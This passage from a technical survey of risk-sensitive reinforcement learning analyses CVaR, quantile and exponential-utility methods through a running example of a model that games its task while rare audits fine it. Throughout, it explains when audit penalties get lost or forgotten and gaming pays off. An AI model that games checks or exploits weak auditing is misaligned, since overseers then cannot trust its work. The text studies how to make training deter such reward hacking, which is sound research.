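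The size of the penalty doesn't affect the size of the step. Returns of -49 and -4,999 both lower the estimate by 0.09975. At a 1% audit rate, the estimate moves by an average of only -0.00075 per gamed rollout, so reaching -49 would take about 65,000 gamed rollouts. The full algorithm compares every estimate with every next-state estimate and usually takes smaller steps when the two are close, but it likewise limits how far a distant target can move an estimate.

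Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) removed the fixed list of quantile levels in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their network, IQN, takes a level between 0 and 1 as input and outputs an estimate of that quantile. It is trained on randomly drawn levels, so it learns a continuous curve from probabilities to returns.

Later methods mostly refined the quantile approach. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists several of them, including networks that force return estimates to increase with the quantile level, which training each estimate separately doesn't guarantee. Another method also learns expectiles, which are similar to quantiles but depend on how far away the extreme returns are.

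### The average can still decide

C51 and QR-DQN learn a distribution of returns for each action but choose the action with the highest average, so the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the choice. If gaming returns 1 with 99% probability and -49 with 1% probability, a C51 learner that had learned this distribution exactly would compute an average of 0.5 and choose gaming over any alternative with a lower average.

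In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) compared two learners that receive identical experience, one tracking average returns and the other tracking distributions of returns. They proved that, for several standard update rules, if each state and action has its own entry in a table, the distributions' averages stay equal to the other learner's averages after every update. Both learners therefore choose the same actions. When the distributions are stored in fixed bins, the proof requires the bins to cover every return that can occur.

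With neural networks, the two kinds of learner behave differently. C51's median score on 57 Atari games was 178% of the human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, the network it modifies. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that predicting a distribution gives the network a richer and more stable training signal. Predicting a distribution improves the estimates but doesn't make the learner more risk-averse.

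To act cautiously, the learner has to apply a risk measure when it chooses actions. IQN makes this easy. To maximise CVaR at risk level α, it samples quantile levels between 0 and α, instead of between 0 and 1, and averages the returns the network predicts at those levels.

### How a rare penalty gets lost

C51 moves any return below its range to the lowest bin, which is -10 in the published range. A caught rollout therefore counts as -10 whether the fine is 11 or 5,000. If the fine in the running example rises to 150, gaming averages -0.5, so a risk-neutral learner should work honestly. C51 instead estimates the average return from gaming as 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × -10 = 0.89, so it games, and no larger fine would change that. The learner underweights the penalty even if it has seen thousands of audits.

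In this case, applying CVaR to the truncated distribution makes the learner choose honest work again. At α = 0.05, the value of gaming is about -1.4, but it is the same for every fine of 11 or more, so the learner can't distinguish a mild violation from a disastrous one.

Widening the range causes a different error. If the 51 bins run from -50 to 10, they are 1.2 apart, and honest work's certain return of 0 falls between the bins at -0.8 and 0.4. C51 splits the probability between these two bins so that the average stays at 0. But CVaR at 5% averages only the worst 5% of outcomes, which all fall in the lower bin, so honest work is valued at -0.8 and appears risky when it is safe. More bins would reduce the error. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that C51 often needs a new range when the size of rewards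 changes, and gives this as a reason why later work moved to quantiles.

Quantile estimates can represent a return of any size, but their resolution in probability is limited. With 200 estimates, the lowest level is 0.25%. Suppose a gamed rollout earns 1, and audits catch one in 1,000 and impose a fine of 2,000, so the average return from gaming is -1. All 200 estimates settle at 1, because fewer than 0.25% of returns are lower. The learner then estimates the average as 1 instead of -1, and the CVaR at α = 0.05 as 1 instead of -39. With the smoothed version of the update, the fine lowers the lowest estimate to about 0.6, but a fine a hundred times larger would lower it no further.

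The learner can also overestimate how often audits happen. At an audit rate of 0.3%, one estimate drops to -49, and since each estimate carries a probability of 0.5%, the learner acts as if audits happened 0.5% of the time. At 1%, two estimates move and the average is exact. Increasing N helps with both errors but requires a larger network output, and Dabney, Rowland and colleagues say that N determines how well the method can distinguish low-probability events. Extreme value methods instead extrapolate the far tail from a fitted curve.

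IQN has no lowest level, but Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues used only 32 random levels for each decision. They report informally that performance on their Atari games was not sensitive to this number. The number matters more when the right choice depends on one rare outcome. With a 1% audit and a fine of 150, all 32 levels miss the caught outcome in 72% of decisions, even if the network has learned the distribution perfectly. A risk-neutral learner would then value gaming at 1 and choose it. Hertwig's students made the same error with small samples from the real gamble rather than from a learned estimate of it.

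Drawing levels only between 0 and 0.05 makes a miss less likely. Misses almost never happen when the audit rate is 1%, but they still happen in about half of decisions when it is 0.1%. The network may also have trouble learning such a narrow drop, because it receives the level through 64 cosine functions, and even the fastest changes by only about 2% between level 0 and level 0.001.

### A plan that changes on the way

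CVaR has a further problem in sequential decisions, even when the distribution is known perfectly. Suppose an unrelated crash again reduces the learner's return by 60, this time with probability 5%. Whether or not the crash happens, the learner then chooses between gaming and honest work, with the usual 1% chance of an audit and fine of 50. It maximises CVaR at α = 0.05.

Viewed from the start, the worst 5% of outcomes are all crashes. If the learner works honestly after a crash, its return is -60. If it games, its return is -59 with probability 99% and -109 with probability 1%, which averages -59.5. Because this average is higher than -60, the best plan includes gaming after a crash.

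After the crash, the learner applies CVaR again, counting only the outcomes still ahead. The 60 is lost whatever it does. The worst 5% of outcomes from gaming now average -9 relative to honest work, so the learner abandons its plan and works honestly. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses the standard term, time inconsistency, for a ranking of actions by risk that can change as the task proceeds.

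An ordinary average doesn't have this problem because the overall average is the weighted average of the branch averages. In this example, the worst 5% of all outcomes is the entire crash branch, not the worst 5% of each branch. CVaR of the total therefore averages every outcome in the crash branch, while a fresh calculation inside that branch averages only its worst 5%.

A learner that chooses actions by CVaR at every state, as IQN does when it samples only low quantile levels, can therefore fail to maximise the CVaR of the total return. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) built a C51-style learner that chooses this way. They acknowledge that the best action depends on the rewards collected so far and that their simpler policy can be suboptimal, but they found that it typically still achieved a high CVaR. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning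 for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) showed that learning with this usual selection rule can converge to a policy that is optimal neither for the CVaR of the total return nor for a version that applies CVaR consistently at each step.

Scoring whole language-model responses avoids this conflict. GRPO gives each response a single return, so it doesn't recompute CVaR partway through.

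### Keeping track of past rewards

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula offers a way to fix this problem. Once the threshold b is fixed, the learner only has to minimise the average shortfall below b. Because this is an ordinary average, the learner can work it out step by step if it knows how much reward it has already collected. In the method Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011, the learner treats the state and the accumulated reward as one enlarged state, finds the best policy for each threshold, and then picks the best threshold.

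In the crash example with b = -50, a crash already puts the learner 10 below the threshold. Honest work leaves the shortfall at 10, while gaming reduces it to 9.5 on average, so the learner games as planned. Without a crash, even a caught rollout ends at -49, above the threshold, so both choices have a shortfall of zero. The CVaR of this plan is -50 - 9.5 = -59.5, as before.

This repair makes the learner carry out its original plan, but a designer may not want that plan. Under it, the learner games after a crash. Because crashes again make up the whole tail, the objective also gives the learner no incentive to avoid gaming when there is no crash.

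The method also has technical weaknesses. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that the learner gets no feedback until the end, when the total shortfall becomes known. In tasks without a fixed end, the calculation reliably finds the right answer only if it starts from a restricted set of functions. Its only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which gives the learner no information.

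The version by Muni and colleagues rewards each change in the shortfall when it happens. In the example, the crash raises the shortfall from 0 to 10, which immediately brings a reward of -10. An undetected hack then brings +1. The policies keep their ranking, and the repeated calculation now converges to the correct solution from any bounded starting point. The learner still has to track a continuous quantity. Muni and colleagues divide it into a grid and prove bounds on the resulting error. One run of their algorithm gives policies for every risk level.

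Another approach gives each branch its own risk level. In the crash example, the level would rise from 0.05 to 1 after a crash, so the learner would use the plain average in that branch. Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on this approach in the 2015 paper discussed earlier. Muni and colleagues report that two later papers, one of them *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), showed that it doesn't always find the best policy.

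Value-at-risk, the quantile itself, does have a step-by-step form. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes a method that learns a separate best action for every quantile level and uses the accumulated reward to decide which level applies. Value-at-risk at 5% is unaffected by the penalty from a 1% audit, since the 5% quantile of the return from gaming is still 1. Luo and Delage therefore average value-at-risk over all levels from 0 to α and combine the result with CVaR.

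### Taking the worst fraction at every step

Iterated CVaR resolves the inconsistency by changing the objective. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a state s at step h, working back from the end of the task, as

V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + CVaR_α(V_{h+1}(s′)) }.

The learner values each state by considering only the worst fraction α of next states, which are valued by the same rule. Past rewards don't affect these values, so the learner has no reason to abandon a plan. In the crash example, it works honestly in both branches.

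A drawback of iterated CVaR is that it gives much more weight to unlikely sequences of bad events than CVaR of the total return does. Suppose a gamed rollout earns 1 if it isn't fined. A first check selects 5% of gamed rollouts at random, and an expert then examines 5% of those and imposes the fine of 50. The probability of a fine is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so gaming earns 0.875 on average. Fined rollouts make up one twentieth of the worst 5% of total returns, so CVaR is 0.05 × -49 + 0.95 × 1 = -1.5. Iterated CVaR is -49, as if the fine were certain, because it takes the worst 5% at each step. Once the first check has selected a rollout, the worst 5% of outcomes is the fine, and at the step before, the worst 5% of next states is selection.

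At α = 0.05, CVaR of the total can treat an outcome as up to 20 times as likely as it is. Iterated CVaR can apply that factor at every random step, so it can reach 400 over two steps and 8,000 over three. Iterated CVaR also depends on how the designer divides the task into steps. If the trainer selected 0.25% of gamed rollouts in a single draw, iterated CVaR would be -1.5, even though the learner would face the same fine with the same probability.

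Du and colleagues recommend CVaR of the total for areas such as finance, where bad situations cost more but aren't fatal. They recommend iterated CVaR where the learner must avoid catastrophe at every stage, as with an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls might fail at any moment. Muni and colleagues say that policies based on iterated risk are harder to interpret and often too conservative. In the audit example, iterated CVaR treats a 0.25% chance as a certainty, and the designer would probably want a reason for doing that.

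As α approaches zero, iterated CVaR becomes worst-path learning. The learner values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the worst possible next state, however unlikely. In the running example, any audit probability above zero then deters gaming if the fine exceeds 1, but the learner still has to discover that an audit is possible. Du and colleagues found it difficult to establish when such a learner can safely stop exploring, because it has no confidence interval for a minimum. A long run of unaudited rollouts makes a high audit rate implausible, but doesn't show that the worst outcome is 1.

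### Exponential utility and discounting

With undiscounted exponential utility, the learner needs neither the accumulated reward nor a new objective. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so rewards already received contribute the same factor to every remaining choice. At β = 0.1, the crash multiplies the weight of every later outcome by exp(6), or about 403, whether the learner games or works honestly. Gaming is still worth 8.1 less than honest work, so the learner makes the same choice before and after the crash.

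Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional And Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning With Provable Regret Bounds*, attribute this to the independence property, which makes step-by-step calculation possible. If a learner prefers one gamble to another, it should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. CVaR violates this in the crash example. Honest work after a crash has a higher CVaR than gaming after a crash, but when each is mixed with a 95% chance of no crash, gaming has the higher CVaR.

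Discounting brings the inconsistency back for exponential utility. A return that starts t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t in the total, which shrinks the effective risk parameter by the same factor, as a change of units would. A plan made at the start therefore applies a risk parameter of βγ^t to a choice at step t, so the plan is less risk-averse for later choices.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1. For a choice 69 steps ahead, the effective β is about 0.05, and after about 135 steps it falls below 0.026, where gaming becomes the better choice in the running example. The initial plan is therefore to game from then on, but a learner that started afresh at that point with β = 0.1 would work honestly. To follow the original plan, the learner needs only the step number, which is much easier to track than accumulated reward. It could instead keep β constant and apply the entropic measure anew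 at each step, which is consistent but no longer maximises the entropic value of the discounted total.

Discounting also weakens a delayed penalty under any objective, and exponential utility is especially sensitive to this. If the audit comes 100 steps after the gaming, a fine of 50 is discounted to about 18.3 when the learner chooses. Under exponential utility with β = 0.1, the value of gaming then rises from -8.1 to 0.49, so the learner chooses to game. Under CVaR with α = 0.05, the value rises from -9 to about -2.7, so the learner still works honestly.

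## How many samples tail-weighted learning needs

Language-model training usually does without an estimate of the return distribution and adjusts the policy directly from the returns of a batch of N rollouts, a method known as policy gradient. For each rollout i there is a direction in parameter space, written ∇log π(i), that makes the rollout more likely. The ordinary update is

(1/N) × sum over i of (R_i - baseline) ∇log π(i).

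The update multiplies each rollout's direction by a number called its push. In the ordinary update, the push is the rollout's advantage divided by N. CVaR and exponential utility change the pushes but keep the same directions.

### The two estimators

For CVaR, start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and hold the threshold b at its best value, the α-quantile of the returns. A small change in the policy also moves the best b, but near a maximum that movement has no first-order effect. Only the average shortfall below b matters, and a batch estimates its gradient as

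(1/(αN)) × sum over rollouts with R_i ≤ b of (R_i - b) ∇log π(i).

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived this estimator in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2015). They set b to the return that ranks αN-th from the bottom of the batch, rounding αN up, so only the worst αN rollouts affect the update. The baseline must be b, whereas the ordinary update allows any constant. If a trainer runs the ordinary update on the worst αN rollouts without subtracting b, the error can be arbitrarily large.

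Because b comes from the same batch, the estimate is biased, though the bias shrinks as 1/√N when returns are continuous. The convergence proof therefore requires the batch size to keep growing during training, and it shows convergence only to a local optimum.

For exponential utility, differentiating -(1/β) log E[exp(-βR)] gives the estimate

-(1/β) × sum over i of w_i ∇log π(i), where w_i = exp(-βR_i) / (sum over j of exp(-βR_j)).

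The weights in a batch add up to one, so their average is 1/N. Every rollout gets a negative push, and the worst rollouts get the strongest one. Subtracting 1/N from each w_i leaves the expected update unchanged and makes the push (1/N - w_i)/β, which is positive for the better rollouts.

### Batches with no penalty, one or several

Suppose a policy games 5% of its rollouts and audits cover a random 2% of all rollouts. The chance that a given rollout is a caught violation is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. As before, honest work returns 0 and gaming returns 1, minus a fine of 50 if caught. At this audit rate gaming averages exactly 0, so a risk-neutral learner is indifferent, while CVaR at α = 0.05 and exponential utility at β = 0.1 both favour honest work. The table gives the results for batches of 512.

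| Caught rollouts in the batch | Share of batches | Total CVaR push on them | Their share of the exponential weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | -1.9 | 21% |
| 2 | 8% | -3.8 | 35% |
| 3 or more | 1.5% | -5.7 or stronger | 44% or more |

With the true probabilities in place of the batch, the two figures would be -0.98 and 12%.

Six batches in ten contain no caught violation. In those batches, the CVaR tail consists of about 25 honest rollouts. If they all return exactly 0, they equal the threshold, so they contribute nothing to the gradient and the policy doesn't change.

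In practice, some honest attempts are worse than others, so CVaR trains on about 25 ordinary failures. Making these failures less likely makes everything else more likely, including gaming. The effect is small, because if honest returns are spread evenly between -1 and 1, the update from one caught rollout outweighs the updates from nearly 700 such batches. But a limit on step size, which is common in language-model training, would shrink the one large update and leave the many small ones unchanged.

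Exponential utility uses every rollout, so a batch without a penalty pushes the learner towards gaming. At β = 0.1 this push is almost as strong as it is for a risk-neutral learner, because the weights for returns of 0 and 1 differ by only about 10%.

When a caught rollout appears, its push under CVaR is -49/25.6 = -1.9, which is 20 times what the ordinary update would give it and enough to dominate the batch. Across batches, the total push on caught rollouts averages -0.98 with a standard deviation of 1.37. A lower α or a larger fine multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so neither reduces the relative error, which is roughly one over the square root of the number of catches. Getting it down to 10% takes about 100 catches, which means 100,000 rollouts or 195 batches. Training runs like those of Li and colleagues, with 40 steps of 256 responses, would contain about ten catches.

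*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size of a CVaR gradient as the tail fraction times N, which is about 26 rollouts here. That figure is right for ordinary failures, but for the audit penalty only caught rollouts count, and there are about 0.5 of them per batch on average.

### Ties and saturation

Too many penalties also stop CVaR from learning. If the audit catches 26 or more of the 512 rollouts, the threshold drops to -49, no rollout falls below it, and every push is zero again. The policy from the earlier example, which games half of its rollouts under a 20% audit, would be caught about 51 times per batch and get no update. Luo and Delage call this a vanishing gradient and say that researchers who assume continuous rewards often overlook it.

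The theory of Tamar and colleagues assumes continuous returns. They suggest adding a little smooth noise when rewards are discrete, and they report no trouble in their experiments on Tetris, where scores are discrete. But a game of Tetris can end with many different scores, whereas a rollout in the audit example returns -49, 0 or 1. Noise would break ties between equal returns, but the resulting updates would mostly reflect which rollouts the noise happened to lower.

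Small groups cause the same failure. GRPO compares perhaps 16 responses to one prompt, and the worst 5% of 16 is 0.8 responses, which rounds up to one. The threshold is then the worst return in the group, so the CVaR update is always zero, even when that return is a fine of 50. A trainer could pool many groups, use a larger α, or learn the threshold separately as Liu and colleagues do.

Exponential weights have no threshold, but the batch still limits how much weight they can give a rare penalty. Suppose β is 0.2 instead of 0.1. With the true probabilities, caught rollouts would carry 95% of the weight. But 60% of batches contain no catch, so caught rollouts carry no weight in those and at most 100% in the rest. Their average share therefore can't exceed 40%, and it comes to 39%. The learner underweights the penalty, although its objective is designed to emphasize it. At β = 0.1 the gap is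 smaller, with an average share of 10% instead of 12%. Averaging the denominator over many batches would remove most of this bias, but at β = 0.2 it would also make updates about twice as large in batches with a catch.

The exponential can also cause numerical problems, since exp(-βR) grows quickly as returns fall. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) gives a gradient formula for deterministic policies that avoids evaluating the exponential. The method differentiates through the action, so it suits continuous actions, such as motor commands, better than discrete ones, such as word choices.

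Several methods try to use the rollouts that CVaR discards. In return capping, which Luo and Delage review, the learner maximises the average of min(R, b), so every rollout contributes to the update. In the audit example with b = 0, a successful gamed rollout counts as 0, the same as honest work. The learner uses all 512 rollouts, but the batch contains no more information about audits.

Changing the search method doesn't supply this information either. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studied agents that look for a cooperative partner when most candidates aren't interested. Policy gradients performed worse as useful encounters became rarer, while an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps the better ones, was unaffected. But an evolution strategy also selects policies by the returns they collect, so gaming would score 1 until an audit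 caught it.

### Guarantees for CVaR

Theorists measure how efficiently an algorithm learns in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of samples that guarantees an error below some ε with high probability. Regret is the total gap, over K episodes, between the objective value of the best policy and that of the policy the learner used.

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the first regret bound for CVaR, which grows as √K/α. The learner builds an optimistic model of the environment from its data and follows the best policy for that model. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an algorithm that can find the best policy for a known model. Rewards can follow any distribution between 0 and 1, including two-valued ones.

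In the 2023 paper quoted earlier for its threshold formula, Wang and colleagues tightened this and proved a lower bound. If a learner chooses one of A actions in each of K episodes, its worst-case regret is at least of order √(AK/α), whatever algorithm it uses. In the hard case, which resembles an audit, one action returns 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise, while another returns 0 with probability α - ε. Their CVaRs are 0 and ε/α, so a small difference in the probability of a rare failure makes a large difference to the objective, and the learner needs many samples to detect that small difference. At α = 0.05, reaching a given average regret takes about 20 times as many episodes as for a risk-neutral learner.

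For these single choices, their algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for any rewards between 0 and 1. An earlier algorithm did so only for continuous rewards, because its margin for sampling error was too small when rewards could tie.

For tasks with many steps and S states, the known lower bound is of order √(SAK/α), while the general upper bound is √(SAK)/α. At α = 0.05, these correspond to 20 and 400 times as many episodes as risk-neutral learning. Wang and colleagues close this gap only if returns have a continuous distribution whose density stays above some minimum, because their proof depends on locating the α-quantile. As an extreme case of the difficulty, they describe fair coin flips scored 0 and 1, where the sample median is equally likely to be 0 or 1 however many flips there are. Audits violate the density condition, and the paper leaves open whether it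 is necessary.

Iterated CVaR, which takes the worst fraction at every step, has a separate set of bounds. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), the best one for learning a policy grows as

SA / (ε²(1-γ)⁴α²).

The effective horizon, 1/(1-γ), is roughly the number of steps that still matter under discounting. Halving α quadruples the bound, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by 16.

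These are all worst-case rates for estimating a value precisely, and a single decision about gaming can need far fewer samples. In the running example, with a 1% audit rate, gaming has the worse CVaR at α = 0.05 when the estimated audit rate exceeds 0.1%. One catch among fewer than 1,000 gamed rollouts puts the estimate above that threshold, and 300 gamed rollouts include at least one catch 95% of the time.

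### Guarantees for exponential utility

For exponential utility, the number of samples grows exponentially. In their October 2026 paper, Bahrami and colleagues study the recursive version, in which the learner applies entropic risk anew at each step. To estimate action values within ε, their method needs of the order of

SA exp(β/(1-γ)) / (ε²(1-γ)²β²)

samples. Learning a good policy can take more, by a factor of at most S or 1/(1-γ)², whichever is smaller. The best earlier bounds had exp(2β/(1-γ)). The known lower bound contains exp(β/(1-γ)) too, so better algorithms can't remove the exponential. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.2.

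Under an exponential objective, even a very rare outcome can determine the value. A fine L multiplies the weight of a caught rollout by exp(βL), so an audit rate of exp(-βL) is enough to give caught rollouts about as much total weight as all the others. At β = 0.2 and L = 50, that rate is one in 22,000. Auditing at that rate lowers the value of gaming from 1 to about -2.5, but a learner would need tens of thousands of gamed rollouts to discover this.

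The theorem assumes a finite table of states and actions, fixed rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action. Tasks with fixed rewards can still include audits, because being caught can be one of the possible next states. The known lower bound itself comes from tasks in which each decision leads to either a state with the highest reward or one with zero reward. To apply the theorem, a trainer would have to rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1 and change β to match.

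A language model earns one reward at the end of a response, so a bound whose exponent grows with the number of steps would overstate the samples it needs. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the learner must play whole episodes and cannot query a simulator. They show that the exponent depends on the maximal return, which can stay constant in tasks with sparse rewards. They consider the exponential growth in samples intrinsic to this kind of risk sensitivity. In the running example, returns span 50, so the exponential factor at β = 0.1 is exp(5), or about 148.

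| Objective | Assumed setting | Dependence on the risk setting | Two-valued returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, one choice per episode | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Regret grows as √(1/α) | Covered |
| CVaR of the total return | Finite table, whole episodes | Regret between √(1/α) and 1/α | Covered by the 1/α bound only |
| Iterated CVaR | Finite table, simulator | Samples grow as 1/α² | Covered |
| Recursive entropic risk | Finite table, simulator | Samples grow as exp(β/(1-γ)) | Covered |
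| Entropic risk, fixed number of steps | Finite table, whole episodes | Samples grow exponentially in β × maximal return | Covered |

None of these guarantees covers a large neural network.

Learning from a fixed dataset also depends on whether the data contain the relevant events. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds for this case, again with an exponential in β/(1-γ). The upper bound also contains the inverse of the lowest frequency with which the best policy visits any state. If the best policy is honest and audits never penalise honest work, that policy never visits the state of having been caught. The lowest frequency is then zero, which makes the upper bound infinite and therefore uninformative.

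Still, their algorithm usefully subtracts a margin from each action's value, and the margin is larger when there is less data about the action. An action missing from the dataset gets the largest possible deduction. The same idea applies to gaming that no audit has yet caught. After 100 gamed rollouts without a catch, an audit rate of 1% remains quite plausible. A learner needs about 3,000 such rollouts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, where CVaR at α = 0.05 would permit gaming.

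### Staging the rare event more often

A trainer who controls the source of the rare event can use importance sampling, which means producing the event more often and correcting for the change. If the event's true probability is p and the trainer produces it with probability q, weighting each rollout with the event by p/q and each rollout without it by (1-p)/(1-q) keeps the averages correct.

Suppose the trainer audits half of the rollouts in the example while the real rate is 2%. Audited rollouts get a weight of 0.04 and the others get 1.96. A gamed rollout still averages 0.5 × 0.04 × (-49) + 0.5 × 1.96 × 1 = 0, as it does at the real audit rate. A batch of 512 averages about 13 catches instead of 0.5, and only about two batches in a million contain none. The relative error in the penalty's contribution to one update falls from 140% to 28%.

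*FIRE* (2022) uses importance sampling to train a program that moves computing tasks between servers that occasionally fail. The simulator triggers failures more often than they really happen, and two importance weights correct each update for the difference. The algorithm also adjusts the simulated failure rate as it learns. Tamar and colleagues tested importance sampling in Tetris at α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, so the tail contained only two games. Training converged more than twice as fast as it did without importance sampling.

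Choosing q is harder when a failure requires a sequence of unlikely events. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) changes the environment's transition probabilities so that failures become common, aiming for the ideal distribution under which the estimate would have no variance. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train a sampler whose choices depend on the current state, and combine several samplers because a system may fail in several distinct ways. Both papers estimate how often a fixed policy fails. Training is harder because the policy keeps changing and the sampler must change with it. In a related approach for language models, the trainer learns to sample the model's rare bad outputs.

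Methods that stage a rare event more often require control over how often it occurs, and someone has to know that the event exists and how likely it really is. Triggering a server failure in a simulator costs almost nothing. When the event is an audit, staging it more often means paying for more audits. Auditing half of the rollouts takes 256 expensive checks per batch instead of about 10. A trainer can spend a fixed budget better by auditing suspicious rollouts more often and correcting for their higher chance of selection.

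Using weights to correct back to 2% is right if 2% is the real probability that faulty code does damage. If 2% was only the audit budget, the trainer has no reason to shrink the penalty for a violation that a more thorough check has found.

### Optimistic exploration

Another way to get more informative samples is to make the learner try actions it knows little about. The algorithm of Keramati and colleagues does this by treating each action's return distribution as better than the data suggest. For an action tried n times, it moves a probability of c/√n from the lowest returns to the highest possible return, where c is a constant that the designer tunes. It then chooses the action with the highest CVaR. This makes rarely tried actions look attractive, so the learner tries them, and the correction shrinks as data accumulate.

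In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, this learner found good policies faster than one that explored at random. It also had fewer episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar during training. For three simulated patients, the rate was 4.2% rather than 11.2%, 1.4% rather than 2.3%, and 1.7% rather than 3.3%. The experiments used α = 0.25, a much larger tail than an audit example needs. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

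Optimism works less well when the bad outcome is very rare, because the correction removes the part of the distribution that contains it. With a 1% audit and c = 1, the correction removes every catch until the learner has gamed 10,000 times. At α = 0.05, the learner would keep preferring gaming until about 12,300 gamed rollouts, of which audits would have caught about 120. Lowering c to 0.1 shortens this period to about 120 gamed rollouts, which will often include no more than one catch.

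### Forgetting a penalty after avoiding it

A learner that has discovered the penalty can later forget it, because avoiding the penalty means it stops collecting examples of it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network and train on a store of recent experience. Once the network had learned to avoid a catastrophe, new experience gradually pushed the catastrophic episodes out of the store. Further training then changed the network's estimates until the dangerous action looked acceptable again, and the catastrophe recurred. This happened even in a toy task with a single continuous state variable and two actions. Large negative rewards didn't solve the problem, since they disappeared from the store along with the episodes.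 A learner with a separate table entry for each state and action doesn't forget this way, because updating one entry doesn't change the others.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Each training batch for this model draws half its states from a permanent store of states that preceded catastrophes and half from a permanent store of safe states. The main learner then subtracts the predicted probability of catastrophe, times a constant λ, from its value targets. In the toy tasks, learners with a fear model avoided the catastrophe indefinitely. In Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, they scored higher in Seaquest and Asteroids and lost fewer lives in Asteroids.

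Methods such as GRPO train on fresh rollouts and keep no long store of past experience, so they retain even less information about past penalties. Suppose the policy in the batch example reduces its gaming from 5% to 0.5%. A caught violation now has probability 0.0001, and 95% of batches contain none. Updates for other prompts change the same parameters and may bring gaming back, and it can then spread for some time before the next penalty.

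A trainer could keep a permanent store of caught violations and train a detector on them, much like a fear model. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the fear model is accurate and rewards lie between 0 and 1, using it lowers average reward by at most λ times the probability that the best policy enters the danger zone. This guarantee is strong only if good behaviour rarely comes near the zone. If honest solutions often resemble hacks, the detector will penalise them too, and it runs on every rollout, whereas audits cover only 2%.

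## Experiments in simulated control tasks

The guarantees above cover small tables of states and actions. For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments, mostly in simulated mazes, vehicles and walking robots. Experiments in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) revealed a failure that the guarantees don't describe, which the paper calls "blindness to success". A CVaR learner can learn to avoid a penalty and then stop learning, even though it regularly finds a safe and good course of action by chance.

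### The Guarded Maze

The main example is a small maze. The agent gains 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, so its return is -32 if it never arrives. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average, which the agent can't foresee. The expected penalty is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose from the extra steps on the long route, so the short route has the higher average return.

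The long route is better under CVaR at α = 0.05. The worst 5% of short-route episodes are the quarter of guarded crossings with the highest charges. Charges follow an exponential distribution, so the charges in this quarter average about 76.

Greenberg and colleagues trained a policy with the standard CVaR estimator on batches of 400 episodes, so only the worst 20 episodes in each batch could affect an update. At first, about 70% of episodes took the short route to the target and about 10% took the long one. Training made the short route less likely, as it should, and the share of long-route episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch. But none of the long-route episodes ranked among the worst 20. Episodes in which the agent wandered without reaching the target had a return of exactly -32, and after about ten updates they made up all of the worst 20 in most batches. The threshold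 b was then also -32, so these episodes contributed nothing to the update. The trained agent avoided the guard but never reached the target.

The running example does not have this trap, because a model that stops gaming is already doing honest work, whereas an agent that stops taking the short route still has to learn the long one. A coding model that has learned to game but not yet to solve the problem may be in the same position as that agent.

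Greenberg and colleagues also prove that waiting won't help. Suppose a fraction F of a policy's returns share the lowest value, and F is larger than α. With N episodes per batch, the probability that a better episode enters the tail in any of the next n updates is at most

n exp(-2N(F - α)²).

With α = 0.05, F = 0.25 and N = 400, about 100 of the 400 episodes in a batch end at the lowest value. The tail holds 20 episodes, so a better one enters it only if fewer than 20 end at the lowest value. The probability of this is at most exp(-32), or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, for one batch and about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ over a million updates. Larger batches make it less likely, because the share of episodes at the lowest value then varies less. The bound is informative only when F is well above α; at F = 0.06, it is 0.92 for a single batch.

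### Gradual caution and harder conditions

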